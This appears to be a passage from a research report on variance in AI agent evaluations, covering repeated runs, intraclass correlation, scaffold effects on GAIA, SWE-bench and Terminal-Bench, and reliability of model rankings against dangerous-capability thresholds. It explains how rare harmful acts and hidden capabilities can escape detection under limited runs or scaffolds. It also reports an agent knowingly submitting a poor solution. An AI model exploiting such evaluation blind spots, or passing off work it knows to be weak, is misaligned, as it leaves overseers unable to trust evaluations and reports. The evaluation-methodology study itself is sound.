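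One example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the agent has to add a method for looping over the pages of a "Paginator" object. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice with nano-agent at temperature 0, and its first 93 tokens were the same both times. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent assumed it knew the file and searched only there. The file was right, but the agent put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it searched a whole directory, looked at the code's structure more carefully and solved the task.

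The paper attributes the opposite outcomes to the early difference in wording. A single pair of runs cannot establish this, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points. The mechanism is plausible, however, because a model chooses each token based on all the text before it. A different first search returns different code, and every later decision depends on that code. If the scaffold had told the agent exactly where to insert the method, both runs would probably have passed, and this task would have added nothing to the variance.

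According to the paper, longer tasks should vary more because early differences have more time to grow, but it includes no test of this. It also does not cover one likely source of variation, shortening or summarising a run's history when it becomes too long. Many commercial scaffolds do this, but both scaffolds in the paper keep the complete history in the context.

### Why the totals are steadier than the tasks

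DeepSWE-preview's scores on nano-agent had a mean of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 points. If each of the 500 tasks had a 31.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500), or 2.1 points. In all 12 configurations, the observed standard deviation is lower than the one calculated this way, though only slightly for Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

The scores vary less between runs than they would if every task had the same chance of success, because tasks differ in difficulty. A standard deviation of 1.0 points means that p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome, averages about 0.05 over the tasks. With the same mean score and equal chances on every task, it would be 0.215. A model that always solved 107 tasks, never solved 293 and had an even chance on the remaining 100 would produce the same mean and standard deviation. The real distribution is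 surely smoother, but most tasks must have success rates close to 0 or 1. A shared disturbance such as a server fault would make the scores vary more, so it could not explain the gap.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For this configuration, the usual 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 points. That interval assumes normally distributed scores, but this configuration was the only one of the 12 that failed the paper's test of normality.

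Results for repeated attempts at each task support the same explanation. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, about 88% would be solved at least once and only 0.5% every time. Retries can still help a great deal, as they did for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0, which gained 24.9 points from four further attempts, the largest gain in the study.

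Successes can be much more scattered on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Claude Code scaffold three times on 107 planning problems, such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling. On the 34 hardest, the agent solved an average of 13.7% per run. It solved 11 of them at least once but only one in all three runs. If each of the 34 had the same 13.7% chance of being solved in each run, about 12 would be solved at least once. The agent therefore seems to have had a small chance on many hard problems, and a single run solved, on average, fewer than half of the 11 that it could solve.

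Li and colleagues call the spread between their overall scores modest, with a largest standard deviation of 6.5 points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. This may be an underestimate, because the third run was the one they judged closest to their main results, and choosing a run for its typical result tends to reduce the measured spread.

### Intraclass correlation

To separate an agent's inconsistency from differences in difficulty, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements agree:

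ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of success rates between tasks, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate. It has the same form as the reliability coefficient of Hardy and colleagues, but it concerns differences between tasks instead of differences between agents. For results that are either right or wrong, the variance formula for scores then becomes

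Var(score) = p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ICC) / N

DeepSWE-preview's results on nano-agent imply an ICC of about 0.77.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA has three levels of questions that require reasoning and tools. FRAMES has 824 factual questions whose answers depend on several documents, and the team sampled 50 of them. Both models in the table could search the web.

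| Benchmark | GPT-4o: success rate | ICC | GPT-5: success rate | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA level 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA level 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

On GAIA, GPT-5 had both higher accuracy and a higher ICC than GPT-4o. The paper concludes that GPT-5's gains reflect ability rather than lucky sampling, and that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. This rule is too strict, because on FRAMES GPT-5 had higher accuracy but a lower ICC, and with 64 runs per question, luck could hardly explain a gain of almost 14 points.

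The ICC can also mislead as a measure of consistency, because it depends on how much the tasks differ. On GAIA level 3, the variance between runs of the same question was only about 0.04 for GPT-4o, compared with about 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results were more predictable because its answers were nearly always wrong, but the paper interprets its ICC of 0.30 as a sign that its results are mostly random. The low ICC means that GPT-4o's few successes were spread over many questions. If it had always solved the same two of the 26 questions and never the others, its success rate would have been similar and its ICC would have been 1. This difference matters when looking for rare successes, because further runs will probably solve new questions if the successes are scattered, but will solve none if the agent only ever solves the same two.

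Estimates of the ICC from a few runs tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.43 after two runs per question, 0.34 after eight and 0.30 after 64. The team estimates σ_b² from the spread of the questions' average scores. With few runs, this spread includes a good deal of chance variation, so the questions seem to differ more than they do. The paper recommends 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

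Some of the variation in this study came from outside the models. The team counted any run longer than 120 seconds as wrong and graded the answers with a language model whose consistency they had not checked.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in a way that does not depend on how much the tasks differ. For a task with success rate p, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely and 1 when the task always ends the same way. They also compare how often each type of action occurs in each run and in what order, because two runs can reach the same result by different paths. A company that has to audit an agent's work may care about the path even if every run succeeds.

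Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the study found that large gains in ability over 24 months had brought only small improvements in reliability. It lists consistency as one of the two areas most in need of research. But its outcome measure reveals little about rare failures. A task that fails in 1% of runs has a consistency of 0.96, and if no failure occurs in the sample, its measured consistency is a perfect 1.

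### How many runs a comparison needs

Developers usually repeat runs to find out whether one agent is better than another. If σ is the standard deviation of a single score and Δ the true difference between two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per agent as

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table applies the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study.

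| True difference | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

At median variance, detecting a gain of 2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the variance would be ten times as large, and the same comparison would take almost 90 runs of each. The calculation covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so it does not show whether the better agent would also score higher on new ones.

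As with scaffolds, an evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to estimate average ability should generally spread the runs over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs and a between-task variance (σ_b²) five times the within-task variance (σ_w²), running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% lower standard error than running ten tasks 40 times each.

This advice can be harmful for rare events. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs on one particular task, four runs of that task have a 4% chance of revealing it, and 40 runs have a 33% chance. If the failure is equally likely on every task, only the total of 400 runs matters, and the chance of seeing it is 98% under either plan. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of whether a rare event depends on the task before deciding how to allocate the runs.

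### Long tasks and occasional insights

An average over hundreds of tasks can hide very large changes in a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that spans several web applications and often takes more than 100 steps. Every agent used the same browser scaffold, and the team reset the applications to the same state before each run. Agents earned partial credit for each correct record or document.

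Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a staff grievance task three times and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. In the worst run, it passed no checks. In the middle one, it recorded the grievance and transferred the employee, then stalled. In the best run, it finished all the personnel records, entered both expenses, created three follow-up tasks, and continued with the remaining work after failing to set up an event. On an expense claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

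Shi and colleagues attribute such swings to early commitments. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left for the rest of the task. They chose these cases as illustrations, which show how much runs can differ but not how often they differ that much. Across the whole benchmark, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt for the four models they tested repeatedly.

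Some results depend on whether the agent has a particular idea. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents can improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems, with 12 hours and eight powerful processors per run. The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six benchmarks. On five of them, the improvement over the published result barely changed between runs. When detecting features in images of Mars, for instance, the agent replaced the original model with a stronger one every time, so the improvement averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

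The sixth benchmark, PFDelta, is about how electricity flows through power grids. The improvements in the four runs were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, and the average, 47.9%, is not close to any of them. The agent found a less obvious way to reformulate the training objective in only two of the runs. When the team allowed the agent only to tune existing settings, the improvement fell to 4.6%, so a scaffold with that restriction would have prevented the agent from finding the reformulation.

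Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from insight vary more than gains from routine engineering. This is plausible, but it rests on a single benchmark that involves an insight, and two successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They use their benchmark to look for the best result an agent can produce, not to rank agents by their averages. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a similar aim, and four runs would often be too few for them.

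### A fixed scaffold in a changing environment

An environment reset to the same starting state can still behave differently afterwards. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line and which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest of six settings, the system shut down a task's sandbox container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the loosest setting had no limit.

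Success rates were 6 points higher without a resource limit than under the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 as agents became able to use approaches that need a lot of memory.

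One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with basic tools, which takes far less memory. The memory limit therefore determines which strategy can succeed, even though people don't normally consider it part of the scaffold.

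Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Scores on 227 problems, each attempted ten times, rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but it did not measure this formally. It recommends that evaluators publish their resource settings and that readers distrust differences of less than 3 points when these settings are unknown or different.

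Repeated runs will not reveal this kind of problem if they all have the same limit. If the only practical route to a dangerous result needs more memory than the container allows, every run will score zero, even though an attacker with more memory could succeed.

### Ten runs and a 1% failure rate

These studies measure ordinary variation well, but they were not designed to find rare events. Most of their tasks are harmless coding, research or office work, and the main outcome is whether the agent succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, scored each run only by whether the tests passed, so deleting an unrelated file would not have changed an agent's score.

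There are also too few runs per task to measure rare failures reliably. Ten runs would usually miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time, and if it occurred once, the estimated rate would be 10%. Even in the 64 runs per question on GAIA and FRAMES, a 1% failure on a given question would have less than a 50% chance of appearing. At a 1% rate, a harmful act that is possible on any task would appear about 50 times in the 5,000 runs of each configuration in the SWE-bench study, but someone would have to examine the runs to find it.

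The small standard deviations may partly reflect defects in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, has since rated the benchmark as flawed. A test that rejects correct solutions pushes a task's success rate towards 0, and a memorised solution pushes it towards 1. Either would reduce the variation between runs.

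## The same models under different scaffolds

When the scaffold is fixed, repeated runs on a large benchmark usually score within a point or two of their average. Changing the scaffold can move a score by much more than that, or hardly at all. Three recent comparisons varied the scaffold while keeping the models and tasks the same, and their results differ on how much the scaffold matters.

### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

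*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) on 53 easier questions (level 1) and 86 harder ones (level 2). Each model attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model thinks, acts, looks at the result and repeats. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater checks the answer and can send the work back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

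The table gives accuracy on the level 2 questions, excluding runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-then-executor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | +26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
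| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | +3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | +1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Opus has the largest gap between two scaffolds, at 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36). GPT-5.5 scores highest with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, but the winner an evaluator published would have depended on which scaffold they fixed.

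Two problems affect the 28-point gap. The first is the connection fault, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct. The gap shrinks to 14 points if all 43 count as wrong answers and grows to 31 if they would all have been correct. In either case, the choice of scaffold mattered for Opus on these questions, but the size of its effect is uncertain by about a factor of two.

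The second, more serious problem is that ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Its agent had to operate a web browser page by page, whereas the others had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one. In that comparison, the difference for Opus is only 1.3 points, and its interval includes zero.

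This also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. He rejected the prediction because the gap between the best and worst scaffold on level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. But the worst scaffold for Sonnet and Opus was ReAct. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as predicted. Gemini fits this pattern less well, since it is a strong model and still gained 11 points from planner-then-executor. The comparison between these two scaffolds is good evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model, since Haiku did far better with one and Gemini with the other, but it is poor evidence that strong models are as sensitive to their scaffold as weak ones.

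The gap statistic tends to overstate the difference between scaffolds. It is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so chance alone makes it positive. For GPT-5.5 on level 2, the gap was 5.8 points. Given the uncertainty in the three pairwise differences, three equally good scaffolds would have produced a gap of about 4 points on average. None of the pairwise differences for GPT-5.5 was statistically significant.

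On level 1, the two planning scaffolds differed by 3 points or less for every model except Haiku, which scored 48% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 23% with planner-then-executor. Starace does not establish why. One possibility is that a weaker model writes worse plans and, without a rater, nothing sends it back to try again.

On level 2, runs averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct, about 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error, 38% of ReAct runs still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A rater may catch the error, or a written plan may help the agent continue after it, but the different tools could also explain part of the gap.

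### Three coding harnesses with similar scores

A second comparison found much smaller differences in score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They used 50 command-line problems from Terminal-Bench Pro, chosen to represent the different parts of the benchmark.

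A given model's pass rates in two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest of these differences had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Token use differed far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

The failures also differed by harness. With Goose, most were reasoning errors. With OpenHands-SDK, agents typically failed because they didn't check their work adequately or ran out of turns. With OpenCode, agents tended to loop through turns without acting until time ran out. Each harness had the same pattern with both models, and Vats and Golev conclude that the patterns come from the harnesses. Two models are a small sample, but if the models had caused the failures, each model should have failed in similar ways across harnesses.

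Harnesses with similar scores can therefore fail for different reasons. Suppose two harnesses each solve 30 of the 50 tasks. In one, 15 of the 20 failures are timeouts after idle turns, and in the other, 15 are mistakes in reasoning. A developer might fix the first harness in an afternoon by prompting the agent whenever it stops acting, which could raise its pass rate well above 60%. The second would probably need a better model. An evaluator checking whether a model lacks a dangerous capability would also draw different conclusions from the two results, because a timeout is very weak evidence that the model could not have done the task.

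Customers would notice the difference as well. An agent that stops and waits delays its user, while one that submits unchecked work may pass on an error that nobody finds. If such errors are occasionally serious, customers would want to know which harness makes them more likely, and they could not learn this from a comparison of pass rates. Vats and Golev did not measure how serious the failures were.

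### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, in which an advisor plans before each action, several actors propose actions and several raters choose among them. A common objection is that commercial coding products, on which their developers have spent far more effort, might give much longer time horizons. METR tested this in February 2026.

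METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex on the same tasks. It compared the results by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the outcome. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

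These percentages show how certain the direction of a difference is, not how large the difference is. A share near 50% could mean that the two scaffolds perform equally, or that they differ greatly but the tasks were too few or too varied to show which is better. METR therefore concludes only that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference to the time horizons of these two models. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

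METR checked whether its measurements had understated the commercial products' performance. It read transcripts from tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. Because Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens it had been allowed, METR also repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

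GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for this kind of work, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that the time horizon would more than double. METR also thinks that extra prompts, such as an instruction not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. A factor of two is large by the standards of the GAIA study, so "no huge difference" does not rule out effects that other evaluators would consider important.

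The transcripts contained failures that would be easy to miss in the totals. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do something, such as save the changes, for a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus used most of its queries in a script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

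METR suggests that GPT-5 did not recognise that it was in an automated test, and that having no user to talk to may have disrupted its behaviour. For the four-step plan, METR suggests that Opus may have a strong tendency to tick items off a list. These are guesses based on individual transcripts, and METR did not count how often the same mistakes occur with ReAct or Triframe. METR is not surprised that the two products failed to beat its own scaffolds, because people mostly use the products interactively and often check on the work, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input.

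Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe. METR therefore compared each commercial product with the more suitable of its two general scaffolds. Using one fixed scaffold for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Why the gaps differ so much

The size of a scaffold effect depends heavily on how bad the worse scaffold is. In a 2025 paper on forecasting the abilities of agents, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues gave scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, which Starace reports as 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. A good deal of extra effort thus added 29 points, but the model is now old and the benchmark has known defects. METR instead compared well-developed scaffolds, in which most of the easy improvements had presumably already been made.

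Lacking a usable search tool can also make a question nearly impossible for an agent, whereas a different arrangement of planners and raters may only change how quickly it reaches the answer. The largest effect in the GAIA study came from comparing scaffolds with different tools. Vats and Golev compared three products built for the same kind of coding work, so any one of them was less likely to lack something essential.

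A third reason is how well the model fits the scaffold. In the SWE-bench study by Bjarnason and colleagues, switching between the same two scaffolds changed Devstral-2's score by 29 points but DeepSWE-preview's by only 3 at its recommended temperature. Researchers who tested only DeepSWE-preview would have concluded that the choice between the two scaffolds hardly matters.

Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The original plan was to leave it on, but the costs were unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help the model more if it cannot otherwise plan at length. If so, the GAIA gaps would be smaller with reasoning on. Nobody has yet tested this on the same questions.

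Finally, small studies can miss real differences. If two harnesses attempt 50 tasks once each and get different results on ten of them, the 95% interval around the difference in their pass rates extends about 12 points either way. The coding study's results therefore do not show that its harnesses are equally good, and the real differences could be large enough to change the order of a leaderboard.

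### Separating models from scaffolds on a leaderboard

Each of these comparisons covers only a few combinations, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, built by Kapoor and colleagues, covers many more. Its software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark and can run any scaffold that accepts a task and returns an answer. The team published results from 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used a specialised scaffold from earlier work, such as SWE-Agent, which has its own commands for editing code. They also built a generalist scaffold that works on several benchmarks.

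Hardy and colleagues analysed a later, larger version of these data, with 29,923 runs, 13 scaffolds and 54 models. The model count treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. They also used a smaller set of runs from another collection, the Harbor Index.

Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational and psychological testing. When a school compares pupils' essays, the marks may depend on the examiner and the essay question as well as the pupil. The theory splits the variation in marks into a part for each source and each combination of sources. It then predicts how much more reliable the comparison would be with more examiners or more questions. In an agent evaluation, models correspond to pupils, tasks to essay questions and scaffolds to examiners.

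Three quantities are central:

- Model variance, V_M, is how much models differ from one another once their results are averaged over tasks and scaffolds.
- Model-scaffold interaction, V_MA, is the variance that arises because a scaffold helps some models more than others. If a scaffold helped every model equally, it would add nothing to this term.
- Inter-scaffold reliability is how well two scaffolds, drawn at random from the same population and used on the same tasks, agree on the order of the models.

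In the GAIA study, GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% on level 2 with ReAct and 77.9% with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Opus scored 55.8% and 83.7%. Averaged over the two scaffolds, GPT-5.5 leads by 77.2% to 69.8%, so each model is 3.7 points from their common mean. Averaged over the two models, Planner-Actor-Rater scores 80.8% and ReAct 66.1%. If the effects of model and scaffold simply added up, GPT-5.5 would score 69.8% with ReAct and 84.5% with Planner-Actor-Rater. It actually scored 6.6 points more than that with ReAct and 6.6 points less with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Opus deviated by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The order of the two models reverses when the scaffold changes because this 6.6-point interaction is larger than the 3.7-point model effect.

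Hardy and colleagues do the same for all models, scaffolds and tasks at once. They use the logarithm of the odds of success because differences between percentages shrink near 0 and 100.

### Why more tasks may not help

If an evaluator uses n_t tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_M / [V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MA/n_a + V_E/(n_t n_a)]

V_MT is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, and V_E is the variance left over in single results. A scaffold's average quality does not appear because it raises or lowers all the models' scores together without changing their order.

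More tasks shrink the terms that contain n_t. They do nothing for V_MA/n_a. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

V_M / (V_M + V_MA/n_a)

Suppose V_M = 1 and V_MA = 0.5. The ceiling is then 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86, with three.

The difference is large enough to change how an evaluator should spend money. Suppose V_MT is 1 and V_E is 3.3, the value used for the variation in single results in Hardy and colleagues' model. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.63. Expanding the benchmark to 500 tasks raises it only to 0.66, while running the original 50 tasks in three scaffolds raises it to 0.83 and takes 150 runs per model instead of 500.

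The leaderboard data show the same limit. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of each of the nine model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of agents that use websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

The same reasoning explains why Hardy and colleagues found rankings of systems much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of models (0.148 to 0.841). In a ranking of systems, differences between scaffolds count as signal, and the remaining error is mostly variation between tasks, which averages out over enough tasks.

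### How far scaffolds agree on the order of models

Inter-scaffold reliability was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). It was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). The interval for Online-Mind2Web is so wide that two scaffolds could rank models almost independently or agree moderately well. But the two intervals do not overlap, so the importance of the scaffold seems to vary between benchmarks.

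These two figures are close to the lowest and highest reliabilities for ranking models, 0.148 and 0.841. With one scaffold, the two formulas have the same denominator, and the only difference is that the numerator for inter-scaffold reliability also includes V_MT/n_t, which is small when there are many tasks. The match suggests that the published reliabilities are for a ranking made with a single scaffold.

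If so, we can estimate how many scaffolds a good ranking would need. On GAIA, the ceiling is 0.325, so the interaction variance is about twice the model variance, and an evaluator would need seven scaffolds to reach a ceiling of 0.75. On Online-Mind2Web, an evaluator would need 17. These figures are as uncertain as the estimates behind them, but they are far more than evaluators normally use.

Each of the nine benchmarks on the leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds, and many models had run in just one. The USACO programming benchmark had 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model had run in both scaffolds. On the short version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of 24 models had. For these benchmarks, the estimates of the interaction between model and scaffold depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The evidence is better for CORE-Bench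 Hard, where 34 models ran in 56 combinations.

The scaffolds were also not chosen at random. Most benchmarks had one generalist scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and two scaffolds this different may disagree more than two generalist ones would. The τ-bench airline data also include the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had excluded because of its data leak. Hardy and colleagues state that their analysis does not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

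Other evidence suggests that rankings may be more stable. According to Starace, Ndzomga's *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (2026) covered 33 scaffolds, more than 70 model configurations and eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores became less accurate when the scaffolds changed, but the order stayed stable. Both findings can be right if some systems are further apart in ability than others. A strong model will beat a much weaker one in almost any scaffold, but two leading models can easily change places.

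One remedy is to combine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using just one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a ranking by average score did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, three of these tests involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was conclusive on its own. Combining benchmarks is also of little use for assessing a particular dangerous skill, since a model's general rank is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a specific attack.

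### Scaffolds change which tasks get solved

The leaderboard data support Vats and Golev's point that similar total scores can conceal different behaviour. Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether scaffolds or models differ more in overall quality, but they estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models in which tasks they are good or bad at. A scaffold may therefore enable an agent to solve some tasks and prevent it from solving others, while its total score stays about the same.

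This task-specific scaffold effect has an estimated standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds. For a task that an agent would otherwise complete half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average for that task raises the chance of success to 74%.

The same shift matters more for rare successes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of runs with a typical scaffold. A shift of one standard deviation in either direction would change that rate to about 13% or 1.8%. In ten runs, an evaluator would have a 75% chance of seeing at least one success with the better scaffold and a 17% chance with the worse one. The size of the shift was estimated from ordinary tasks, and nobody knows whether it is the same for dangerous ones. Still, a scaffold with an average overall score can be a poor choice for the task that matters.

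### Chance or a particular combination

Hardy and colleagues could not fully separate scaffold effects from luck. If a model fails a task with one scaffold and solves it with another, the first scaffold may be generally worse for that task or for that model. Either effect shows up as a pattern across many runs. That specific combination of model, task and scaffold may also tend to fail, which is a three-way interaction. Or the agent may have been unlucky, as happens even when nothing changes between two runs.

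As Hardy and colleagues note, an evaluator has to run the same combination several times to distinguish the three-way interaction from chance. If the agent fails in nine runs out of ten with the first scaffold and one out of ten with the second, chance is an unlikely explanation. The leaderboard rarely contains more than one run per combination, so they merge the two sources into a single term, V_E. This doesn't harm their reliability estimates, because either source can disturb a ranking.

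For rare failures, the merged term may contain the most important information. If a model commits a harmful act only in a certain scaffold and on a certain task, that is a three-way interaction. With one run per combination, it could not be distinguished from chance. Starace's three attempts per question are a step towards separating the two, but they would usually miss an event that occurs in 1% or even 10% of runs.

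### Scores and fixed thresholds

Dangerous-capability evaluations usually measure whether a model exceeds some threshold rather than how it ranks against other models. This makes them more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, because a scaffold that raises every model's score by 15 points leaves the ranking unchanged but can push several models over the threshold.

The choice of scaffold could determine which models a policy covers. If a policy applied to any model that scored above 70% on GAIA level 2, it would cover only GPT-5.5 when the evaluator used ReAct, but every model except Haiku with either of the other two scaffolds. No such policy exists and GAIA is a harmless test, but the arithmetic would be the same for a test of cyberattacks.

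Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient for this, called absolute reliability. Its error term also includes the average quality of the scaffolds and the average difficulty of the tasks, so it cannot exceed the reliability of the ranking. On the leaderboard data, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability for all nine benchmarks, and for several it stayed near zero even as the number of tasks increased. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data contain too little signal for any reliable absolute score.

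## Experiments with hints about the structure of a task

A structural hint can give an agent the location of its target, the method to use or the order of the steps. Each kind removes a decision that the agent could have got wrong.

### A page of notes for a lamp maker

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) gives a harmless example, in which the model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo by chat. Sol had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to produce as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it produced two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the records to build a simulation of the first two shifts, in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the traffic. The score is the number of working lamps that reach the client by the deadline.

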